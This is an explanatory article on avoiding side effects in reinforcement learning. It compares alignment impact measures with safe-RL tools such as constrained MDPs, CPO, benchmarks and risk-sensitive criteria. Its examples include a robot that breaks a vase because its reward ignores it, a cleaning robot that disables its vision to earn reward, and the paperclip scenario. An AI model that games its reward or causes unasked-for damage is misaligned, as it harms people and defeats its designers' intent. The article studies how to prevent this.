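# Avoiding side effects: impact measures in AI alignment and the safe reinforcement learning tradition

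## What is a side effect, and which two traditions try to prevent it?

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. A side effect is a change to the environment that the agent's task did not need and that its reward function leaves out. The usual example is a robot that has to cross a room. Its designer rewards it only for reaching the other side, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot walks into the vase and breaks it, because going around would take longer and an intact vase earns no reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a robot moving a box, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds scratched furniture and bumped humans to the possible damage. In every version, the robot is working properly and doing what its reward function favours.

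*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds a second example to the vase, an agent whose task is to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, whereas the robot can cross the room without breaking the vase if it takes a little longer. Irreversibility alone therefore can't define a side effect, and a ban on all irreversible changes would prevent the agent from making the omelette its designer wants. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, DeepMind research scientist Victoria Krakovna briefly defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective.

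A side effect need not be bad under this definition. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. But they expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, and an arbitrary change is more likely to make it worse than better.

### The robot's problem in symbols

Both research traditions start from the same model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" refers to the condition that a state must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*,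 a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook.

Suppose the floor of the room is a grid. The robot stands one square west of the vase, and the goal is two squares east of the vase. A state records which square the robot occupies and whether the vase is intact. The actions are single steps north, south, east and west. A step east from the starting square takes the robot onto the vase's square and always breaks the vase. The reward is 1 for the step that reaches the goal, where the episode ends, and 0 for every other step.

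A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from time $t$ onwards, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

With $\gamma$ close to 0 the agent looks only at the next reward, and with $\gamma$ close to 1 it gives distant rewards nearly full weight. Since transitions and policies can both involve chance, the agent maximises the expected return, and two functions keep track of it. The value function is the expected return from a state when the agent follows $\pi$:

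$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The Q-function is the expected return when the agent first takes a particular action and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,] = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

An asterisk marks the same quantities under the best possible policy, so $V^{*}(s) = \max_a Q^{*}(s,a)$. In every state, an optimal agent takes an action with the highest $Q^{*}$.

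With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct route east takes three steps, so the reward of 1 is discounted twice and $Q^{*}(s,\text{east}) = 0.9^2 = 0.81$. The detour takes five steps and begins with a step north, so $Q^{*}(s,\text{north}) = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. The robot therefore goes east and breaks the vase, for a gain of about 0.15 over the detour. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), both routes would be worth 1, and whether the vase broke would depend on how the program breaks ties.

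By the same arithmetic, the robot that spares the vase gives up about 0.15 of its return, while the cook who spares the eggs gives up all of it. Krakovna and colleagues relied on this gap, because a moderate penalty on disruption can exceed what the robot gains by walking into the vase but not what the cook gains by breaking eggs. The gap is not guaranteed, because if the only way around the vase took fifty steps, the detour would be worth less than 0.01, and a penalty mild enough to permit the omelette might also permit breaking the vase. Whether a task "needs" a change is therefore partly a matter of degree, and it depends on how much delay or lost reward the designer would accept to prevent the change.

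### Rewards that leave something out

A misspecified reward function omits or distorts something its designer cares about. The vase is a case of omission. Distortion causes a different kind of failure, as when the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is rewarded for seeing no mess and disables its own vision to earn the reward.

A reward function has to return a number for every state and action. If the designer has made no provision for the vase, that number is the same whether the vase is whole or in pieces, so an agent that maximises the sum of these numbers treats the vase as worthless. It does so even though the robot in the grid has the vase in its state and can predict the breakage perfectly, because the prediction makes no difference to any Q-value. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, made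 the same observation about the consequences of completing a task, most of which have zero reward because nobody assigned them any. Amodei and colleagues concluded that an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

Better learning therefore does not solve the problem. Lindner and colleagues define side effects accordingly, counting only those that would remain if an oracle gave the designer an optimal policy for the stated reward. Practice would help a clumsy robot that hit the vase because it had not yet learned to steer, but in the grid above, practice leads the robot to the short route.

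A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase to the reward. In the example, any penalty above about 0.15 sends the robot around it. This works for every harm that the designer thinks of in advance, but there are too many possible harms to list. Amodei and colleagues mentioned shorted electrical sockets and damaged walls, and doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave the example of a factory, where rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy but penalising the multitude of possible side effects is hard. Lindner and colleagues described the same difficulty by splitting the reward into a task part and an environment part. A designer tends to get the task part roughly right, having built the agent for that job, but the environment part has to cover everything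 else that the agent could affect.

Standard advice on reward design can also lead designers to leave side effects out of the reward. In their chapter, Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how, since an agent rewarded for taking chess pieces may learn to take pieces and still lose the game. A designer who follows this advice literally will reward an agent only for reaching its destination. Sutton and Barto also suggest negative rewards for a can-collecting robot when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it, so their advice allows penalties for side effects, but it gives designers no way to know when their list of penalties is complete.

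Researchers in logic-based AI met a related difficulty much earlier. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is that a logical account of what an action changes does not by itself imply that everything else stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that stating which of N properties each of M actions leaves unchanged takes almost M times N extra statements. Logicians have more or less solved the technical version with a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. But this rule only helps a program predict the world, while a reward designer has to give the agent a reason to leave the world alone.

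Amodei and colleagues argued that side effects are similar across very different tasks, so they should not be left to each designer to handle task by task. Knocking over furniture is probably bad whether a robot is painting, cleaning or carrying boxes, so a general solution might transfer from one task to the next. In practice, designers revise a reward function several times as they notice unwanted behaviour, but Lindner and colleagues noted that this is tedious and does not guarantee good behaviour in new situations.

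### Two research traditions

The older tradition is safe reinforcement learning (safe RL), which took its central tools from operations research and control engineering, where engineers often had one controller and several objectives. Routledge's description of Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes (MDPs) lists delays, losses and throughput, all everyday concerns in running a telecommunications network. A constrained MDP keeps one of these quantities as the reward and limits the others. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defined the field as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where the system must perform reasonably well, respect safety constraints, or both, during learning or in use. The survey also covered criteria that guard against the worst case or against risk, and methods that change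 how the agent explores. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) reports that the constrained formulation has since become the prevalent one, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also presents safe RL as reward maximisation under hard constraints, cost budgets and safety requirements. The harms in the 2025 survey's examples include a torque that would damage a robot arm, too small a gap between two cars, a drone outside its permitted altitudes and an excessive dose of a drug. In each case, an engineer knows the harm before learning begins and can express it as a number.

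The other tradition belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment researchers took up side effects in the mid-2010s. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed them among five research problems and asked whether a cleaning robot could leave its surroundings undisturbed "without manually specifying everything the robot should not disturb". The following year, *AI Safety Gridworlds* supplied a small test environment based on the puzzle game Sokoban. Krakovna, Turner and others then proposed impact measures, which quantify how much an agent has changed the world and don't require a list of harms. Part of the motive was to prevent much larger harms than broken vases. On AXRP, Krakovna described the standard story of a system that turns the earth into paperclips as an example of a side effect. She presented avoiding side effects as a minimal form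 of alignment, because "have little impact" might be easier to specify than the whole of human values. In the same interview, though, she doubted that an impact measure could be useful without drawing on human values at all.

There is some reason to think that the two traditions are solving the same problem in different vocabularies. Both use MDPs, and both ask an agent to give up some return to avoid damage. In the grid, a safety engineer's cost on breaking the vase and an alignment researcher's penalty on changing the room could make the robot take the same detour. Krakovna and colleagues themselves wrote that machine learning had mostly studied side effects under the heading of safe exploration, a branch of safe RL.

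Amodei and colleagues treated side effects and unsafe exploration as separate problems. They traced side effects to a wrong objective, and unsafe exploration to the learning process, as when a robot with a correct objective tries using a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Kushwaha and colleagues treat alignment as complementary to safe RL, in that a designer could combine a learned reward with safety constraints. Whether harm occurs during or after training cannot be the whole difference, because García and Fernández's definition of safe RL covers both, and a constraint can apply to a fully trained policy. A more promising difference is whether someone has listed the harms in advance. Safe RL normally starts from a list of harms to avoid, such as breaking a vase, while work on impact measures starts from the worry that nobody will list them. If a penalty computed without that list is just another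 cost function, the two traditions share a problem as well as a model. Their relationship is less simple if the penalty needs information that no cost function in a constrained MDP can carry, or if it works only once someone has decided what matters.

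## How does a constrained MDP keep an agent within a safety limit?

A constrained MDP (CMDP) keeps reward and harm in separate accounts. It adds two things to an ordinary MDP, and the designer supplies both. A cost function $c(s,a)$ gives the amount of a named harm that each action causes in each state, and a budget $d$ sets the largest expected total cost that the designer will accept. For the robot and the vase, $c$ could be 1 for the step that breaks the vase and 0 for every other step. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return from the start of a run. Its expected cost has the same form, with costs in place of rewards:

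$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The agent's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) defines the problem as minimising one cost while keeping others under their limits. This is equivalent to maximising a reward under the same limits, because the reward is the first cost with its sign reversed. A designer can add more cost functions, each with its own limit, such as one for collisions and one for energy.

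Suppose a robot has to choose once between two routes. The fast route earns 10 and costs 1, the slow route earns 8 and costs 0, and the budget is 0.5. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected return is $8 + 2p$ and its expected cost is $p$. The expected cost can be at most 0.5, so the best policy sets $p = 0.5$ and earns 9 on average. A robot that could not randomise would have to take the slow route and earn 8, because the fast route costs twice the budget.

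An ordinary MDP never requires randomisation, since the agent can always pick one of the best actions in each state and stick to it. A constraint changes this because the best behaviour that satisfies it may be a mix of two fixed choices. The example shows that one constraint is enough, though Kushwaha and colleagues mention randomisation in connection with several. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proved that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. With one constraint, then, a robot with thousands of states needs to randomise between two actions in at most one of them.

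The budget also limits only the average cost. If a cost of 1 stands for a broken vase, the optimal robot in the example breaks a vase in half of its runs on average and still stays within its safety limit.

### Finding the best policy by counting visits

When the designer knows all the transition probabilities, linear programming can find the best policy. The method works with how often the agent takes each action in each state, and leaves the policy until the end. Let

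$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

be the discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, and the expected cost is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. Both are linear in $x$, so the problem becomes

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d,$$

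$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\, x(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The last line keeps the frequencies physically possible, because the visits to a state have to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Once a solver has found the best $x$, dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability of each action in that state. In the two-route example, the frequencies are simply $p$ and $1-p$.

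The resulting policy depends only on the current state. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994) showed that such stationary policies are optimal for discounted constrained MDPs, even when the sets of states and actions are countably infinite.

Unlike ordinary MDPs, CMDPs do not always satisfy Bellman's principle of optimality, by which an optimal policy remains optimal from any state it reaches. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) pointed out that when limits apply to expected frequencies, a CMDP's only optimal policy can violate this principle. Suppose a robot is sent at random, with equal probability, to an empty wing of a building or to a wing with a vase in the way. With a budget of 0.5, the robot may break the vase every time it meets one, because the expected cost averaged over both wings is still 0.5. If it had started in the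 second wing, the same behaviour would cost 1 and exceed the budget. According to the same paper, a limit that applies to each actual run avoids this problem.

### The multiplier as a price

The second classical method turns the constraint into a penalty. The Lagrangian subtracts from the return any spending above the budget, at a price $\lambda \ge 0$ per unit of cost, and credits any saving at the same price:

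$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Since $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, maximising the Lagrangian for a fixed $\lambda$ means solving an ordinary MDP with reward $r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$, which any standard method can do. In the example, the fast route is then worth $10 - \lambda$ and the slow route 8. The robot takes the fast route if $\lambda < 2$ and the slow route if $\lambda > 2$, and the two routes are equally good if $\lambda = 2$.

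To find the right price, let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value that the Lagrangian can take at price $\lambda$. This number is never lower than the best return within the budget, because a policy that keeps to the budget has nothing subtracted from its return and may get a credit. The lowest value of $g$ is therefore the tightest upper limit that prices can provide. For the two routes,

$$g(\lambda) = \max(10 - \lambda,\ 8) + 0.5\lambda,$$

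which falls from 10 at $\lambda = 0$ to 9 at $\lambda = 2$ and rises again afterwards. The minimum of 9 equals the return from the coin toss, so the multiplier is 2. It also measures what a looser limit would be worth. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.6 lets the robot take the fast route on 60% of runs and earn 9.2, a gain of 2 per unit of budget. With a budget of 1 or more, the limit no longer holds the robot back and the price drops to 0. The penalty of about 0.15 that sends the robot around the vase in the grid is a price of this kind, namely the return the robot gives up for each vase it spares.

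The duality gap is the difference between the minimum of $g$ and the best return within the budget. Here it is zero only because the robot may randomise. If the robot had to commit to one route, its best return within the budget would be 8 while the minimum of $g$ stayed at 9, leaving a gap of 1. Randomising closes the gap because any mixture of two achievable sets of visit frequencies is also achievable, which makes the problem linear. For finite states and actions, a zero gap follows from linear programming theory as long as some policy meets the budget. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) proved that the gap is also zero for countably many states under suitable conditions.

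Many proofs about learning algorithms assume the Slater condition, which Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, describe as standard. It requires at least one policy that stays strictly below the limit. In the two-route example, a budget of 0 violates this condition because no policy can go below 0. Every Lagrange multiplier from 2 upwards then gives the same minimum of 8. The duality gap is still zero, but no single multiplier is determined, and an algorithm that searches for one could let it grow without limit.

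Even with zero duality gap, no fixed penalty in the reward makes the coin toss the robot's only best choice. At a penalty of 2, the robot is indifferent between all mixtures of the two routes, including always going fast, which uses twice the budget. At 1.9 it always goes fast, and at 2.1 it always goes slow. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that a weighted sum of reward and cost needs tuning and does not guarantee that the agent will respect the limit.

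Instead of fixing the price, an algorithm can adjust it as costs come in. After each round of learning, the dual update sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The price rises when the agent spends more than the budget and falls when it spends less. Suppose the two-route robot starts at a price of 0 with $\alpha = 0.5$. It takes the fast route and overspends by 0.5, so the price rises by 0.25 in each round. For eight rounds the robot goes fast every time, at double the budget. After that, if it breaks ties in favour of speed, the price moves back and forth between 2 and 2.25 and the robot alternates between the routes. Its cost then averages 0.5 across rounds, although no single round uses the coin-toss policy. The update finds the right price, but the robot overspends while it is searching.

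### Learning with neural networks

For most robots, nobody can write down the transition probabilities, so the linear programme cannot be used. Instead, the policy is usually a neural network, and the algorithm estimates returns and costs from sampled runs. A network of limited size may not be able to represent every mixture of the policies it can represent, so the argument for a zero duality gap does not automatically apply.

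The simplest algorithms are Lagrangian versions of standard ones, such as Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which improve a policy in small steps. Both rely on the advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. PPO-Lagrangian runs the current policy and records rewards and costs. It trains one network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost, then uses them to compute a reward advantage $A$ and a cost advantage $A_c$. It makes actions with a high $A - \lambda A_c$ more likely, performs the dual update and repeats the process. An existing PPO implementation needs only a second prediction network and one line of code for $\lambda$.

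The multiplier lags behind the policy, as it did for the two-route robot. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes how the agent behaves unsafely while the multiplier is small and too cautiously once the multiplier is large, so costs swing around the limit. A larger step size speeds up the correction but makes the multiplier more likely to overshoot.

Joshua Achiam and colleagues tried to keep each intermediate policy close to the limit with an algorithm that they introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), or CPO. The difficulty is that the algorithm has to judge the cost of a new policy $\pi'$ before anyone has run it, using data from the old policy $\pi$. An exact identity connects the two:

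$$J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu_{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\mu_{\pi'}$ is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in each state, which has not been observed. CPO replaces it with $\mu_{\pi}$, the old policy's share. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this changes neither the estimate nor its gradient at the old policy. The estimate is therefore good for small policy changes and gets worse for larger ones.

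CPO therefore limits the size of each change. Its limit, the trust region, applies to the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\bar{D}_{KL}$, a measure of how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. In each round, CPO looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi'} \ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu_{\pi},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu_{\pi},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta.$$

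The first condition limits the new policy's predicted cost, and the second keeps the policy within the trust region. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large network, so CPO replaces the reward and cost terms with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one, as *TRC* (2023) explains, and solves the simpler problem. It shortens the proposed step if it would still break the cost limit, then collects new data with the updated policy and repeats the procedure.

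CPO's authors had first derived an update that penalises divergence and comes with a stronger guarantee, but with discount factors close to 1 its steps were too small to be useful. The trust region allows larger steps in exchange for a weaker promise. If the current policy is within its budget and the algorithm solves the problem above exactly, the next policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi') \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

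where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The last term can be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it comes to 140, so an agent with a budget of 25 could in principle spend 165 without contradicting the theorem. Sampling error and the approximations come on top of that. Kushwaha and colleagues credit CPO with nearly satisfying its constraints at every step. By contrast, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list it with no safety guarantee at all, either during training or afterwards. Given the size of the error term, their listing is the better guide to practice.

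### What the benchmarks found

In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that report costs separately from rewards. Their software included CPO and the Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO, so researchers could compare the algorithms on the same tasks. Belouadah and colleagues cite the 2019 results as evidence that simpler methods, which use only gradients, can match or beat methods such as CPO that solve a quadratic problem at every step. Ray and his co-authors still saw "a need for stronger and/or better-tuned algorithms".

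Safety-Gymnasium, released in 2023, has become a common benchmark. Some of its tasks reward a simulated animal or humanoid for moving forward and assign a cost for excessive speed, while others reward a robot for reaching goals and assign a cost for entering unsafe regions. Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 algorithms on nine of these tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per algorithm. The algorithms included their own, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), and C-TRPO, a 2025 relative of CPO whose trust region is meant to contain only safe policies. The table shows return and then cost at the end of training on the four navigation tasks.

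| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.78 / 22.0 | 22.58 / 26.9 | 19.34 / 24.8 | 23.79 / 23.7 |
| PointButton | 9.05 / 24.1 | 7.02 / 25.0 | 6.50 / 28.9 | 10.15 / 24.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.70 / 26.8 | 26.67 / 27.4 | 23.07 / 28.3 | 27.11 / 24.0 |
| CarButton | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.65 / 34.8 | 0.70 / 23.4 |

CPO and C-TRPO each finished above the limit on three of the four tasks, by margins larger than the reported uncertainty. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on two, but by amounts that could be noise. C-TRPO stayed under the limit on all five locomotion tasks. These results are averages over the last 100 rounds of training, so where agents exceeded the limit, they were still doing so late in training.

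CSPO kept the cost under 25 on all nine tasks. It keeps the ordinary multiplier but adds a correction only when the cost is over the limit, which changes the policy immediately, before the multiplier has adjusted. The correction is proportional to the excess cost, and it is weaker where a small change to the policy would change the cost sharply, because a strong correction there would overshoot. This is a plausible remedy for the lag, but the comparison comes from the paper that introduced CSPO, which set the strength of the correction separately for locomotion and navigation. The results for CPO are harder to dismiss, because nine years after its publication it still exceeds the limit on simulated tasks with a single, precisely defined cost.

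### Averages, chances and certainties

Many designers would not accept a robot that breaks a vase on every second run, whatever its average. Wachi and colleagues list seven ways to write a safety constraint, which differ mainly in whether the limit applies to an average or to every run, and to a total or to each step. The next table shows five of these types applied to the two routes. Its entries are based on the assumptions that the fast route does all its damage in one step, that entering an unsafe state causes this damage, and that nothing is discounted. Each limit is 0.5.

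| Constraint | Condition | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)] \le d$ | Coin toss, earns 9 |
| Expected per step | $\mathbb{E}[c(s_t,a_t)] \le d_t$ at every step | Coin toss, earns 9 |
| High probability | $\Pr(\text{ever unsafe}) \le d$ | Coin toss, earns 9 |
| Almost-sure total | $\Pr(\sum_t c(s_t,a_t) \le d) = 1$ | Slow route, earns 8 |
| Almost-sure per step | $\Pr(c(s_t,a_t) \le d_t) = 1$ at every step | Slow route, earns 8 |

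"Almost sure" means with probability 1. Requiring this certainty lowers the robot's return by 1 unit here, consistent with Wachi and colleagues' observation that such constraints usually increase safety and reduce reward.

Any policy that satisfies an almost-sure limit also satisfies the corresponding limit on the average, because a quantity that never exceeds $d$ cannot average more than $d$. The coin toss shows that the reverse fails. A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also implies the same limit on the probability of ever being unsafe, because every run that goes wrong contains at least one unsafe step. The reverse fails here too. A robot that enters a forbidden area on one run in a hundred, and then stays there for 50 steps, has a 0.01 probability of being unsafe but an expected count of 0.5 unsafe steps. Engineers can therefore use the expected count as a cautious substitute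 for the probability, which is much harder to optimise directly. The substitute can be far too cautious when failures are rare but long.

Per-step limits suit harms that a single violation can cause, such as damage from excessive torque, but they don't control accumulation. If the fast route did 0.25 of damage at each of four steps, it would satisfy a per-step limit of 0.5 but do 1 in total. Wachi and colleagues proved that a limit on the total can be rewritten as a series of per-step limits, each equal to whatever remains of the budget. A robot that may make three scratches and has already made two may make one more. The designer cannot write these limits down in advance, because they depend on what has happened so far in the run, so the agent has to carry the remaining budget as part of its state. When the original limit applies to the average total across runs, the per-step limits also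 depend on the policy being evaluated.

When costs cannot be negative and the limit is 0, all five types are equivalent, because the average can be zero only if no run causes harm. The choice between them matters only if the designer is willing to tolerate some harm.

Discounting creates another loophole because, as Yu and colleagues note, a limit on discounted cost need not limit the long-run average. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that does nothing harmful before step 29 and causes a cost of 1 at every step from then on has a discounted total of about 0.47. This is within a limit of 0.5, even though the agent's long-run average cost is the maximum possible. A discount factor that suits rewards can therefore be a poor choice for damage, and Wachi and colleagues' definitions give the cost its own discount factor.

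About half of the algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list constrain the expected total, the type of constraint that limits any single run the least. It is popular because it has the same form as the return and so fits directly into the Lagrangian.

All seven types take the cost function, or the set of unsafe states, as given. Wachi and colleagues include the cost function in the problem definition, and Yu and colleagues assume that the agent knows its costs from the start and must learn only how the world responds to its actions. Some researchers learn cost functions from human judgements, which people then have to supply. If a designer leaves the vase out of the cost function, the robot in the grid can break it and still satisfy every constraint in the table with certainty, at a multiplier of 0.

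## What does risk-sensitive control protect against?

The two-route robot could go fast on half of its runs because its budget limited only the average cost. It also maximised average return. Risk-sensitive methods replace the average with a summary that gives bad runs more weight than good ones.

García and Fernández divide safe RL methods into those that change the optimality criterion, which is the quantity the agent maximises, and those that change how the agent explores. They list four kinds of criterion. The constrained criterion covers CMDPs. The worst-case criterion depends only on the worst possible outcome, and risk-sensitive criteria have a parameter that sets the degree of caution. The fourth group contains other measures, mostly from finance. García and Fernández acknowledge that the divisions are not strict, since a constrained agent still maximises the ordinary expected return,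 and a new criterion also changes how an agent explores.

### Two routes with the same average

Suppose a delivery robot can use a corridor or a flight of stairs. The corridor gives a return of 16 when it is clear and 4 when it is crowded, with equal probability. The stairs give 11 on 19 runs out of 20, but on the remaining run the robot falls and gets −9. Both routes give 10 on average, so an ordinary RL agent ranks them equally. The variance of the return is 36 for the corridor and 19 for the stairs, although only the stairs can lead to a fall.

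**Exponential utility.** Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced this criterion to MDPs in 1972, in what *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes as the first study of risk-sensitive MDPs. Write $R$ for the return of a whole run. The agent maximises the expected value of $u(R) = (1 - e^{-\beta R})/\beta$, where a positive $\beta$ makes it risk-averse. Each extra unit of return then adds less utility than the one before, while losses count for more and more. Converting the expected utility back into units of return gives the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that the agent would value as highly as the gamble. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) writes it as follows, and a Taylor expansion gives the approximation on the right:

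$$U_\beta(R) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

Authors disagree about the sign of $\beta$, and García and Fernández's survey uses both conventions on the same page.

For small $\beta$, the agent mainly penalises variance. With $\beta = 0.05$, the corridor is worth 9.11 and the stairs 9.35, so the agent takes the stairs. With $\beta = 0.5$, a fall weighs about 22,000 times as much as a successful climb. The corridor is then worth 5.38 and the stairs −3.01, so the agent takes the corridor. At this $\beta$, the variance approximation would give 1 for the corridor and 5.25 for the stairs, and an agent using it would take the wrong route. García and Fernández warn that criteria based on variance do not suit problems where a policy with a small variance can carry a large risk. They add that penalising variance penalises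 good luck as much as bad.

Exponential utility is practical in long tasks because the rewards an agent has already earned don't affect which action is best. Since $e^{-\beta(x+y)} = e^{-\beta x}e^{-\beta y}$, those rewards multiply the exponential term for every available action by the same factor. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, note that few other utilities let an agent decide from the current state alone. Discounting slightly weakens this advantage because it shrinks the effective $\beta$ at every step, so the agent becomes less cautious over time and its best policy depends on the time step.

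The exponentials also cause numerical trouble. With $\beta = 0.5$, a return of −2,000 requires the computer to evaluate $e^{1000}$, which is too large for ordinary double-precision arithmetic. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, trained agents on a 10-by-10 grid with a cliff, where one move in five could go astray. Risk-averse agents took a longer path away from the edge, while risk-seeking agents stayed close to it. At a risk-aversion strength of 10, the learned values grew out of control and the agent could no longer reach its destination. A designer therefore can't make an agent safer simply by increasing $\beta$.

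**The worst case.** Matthias Heger's criterion of 1994 ignores how likely the outcomes are:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w \in \Omega_\pi} R(w)$$

Here $\Omega_\pi$ is the set of runs that can occur under policy $\pi$. The corridor scores 4 and the stairs −9, so the agent takes the corridor. In Heger's own example, as García and Fernández retell it, one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst case of $44 + 2\gamma$, while a second policy has an expected return and a worst case of $310 + 2\gamma$. The second policy's expected return is one unit lower, but its worst case is 266 units higher.

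The loss is not always so small. If the robot could also fall in the corridor once in a million runs, both routes would have a worst case of −9, and the criterion would rank them equally. Heger's learning algorithm, $\hat{Q}$-learning, has a related weakness. It lowers its estimate of an action whenever it observes a worse result and never raises it, so a single freak accident can permanently rule out an action. Chris Gaskett tested the algorithm in 2003 on a cliff task with random movements and found that its extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

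**Conditional value at risk.** Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give a formula that also works when outcomes are discrete:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{z}\Big\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - R,\ 0)\big] \Big\}$$

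With $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst tenth of runs on the stairs is half falls and half ordinary climbs, so its average return is $(-9 + 11)/2 = 1$. The formula gives the same answer at $z = 11$. Value at risk, an older measure, is only the return at the edge of the worst tenth. For the stairs this is 11, and it would still be 11 if a fall lowered the return by a million.

At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR equals the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. The robot prefers the corridor when $\alpha$ is below 1/7 and the stairs when $\alpha$ is between 1/7 and 1.

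| Criterion | Corridor | Stairs | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = 0.05$ | 9.11 | 9.35 | Stairs |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = 0.5$ | 5.38 | −3.01 | Corridor |
| Worst case | 4 | −9 | Corridor |
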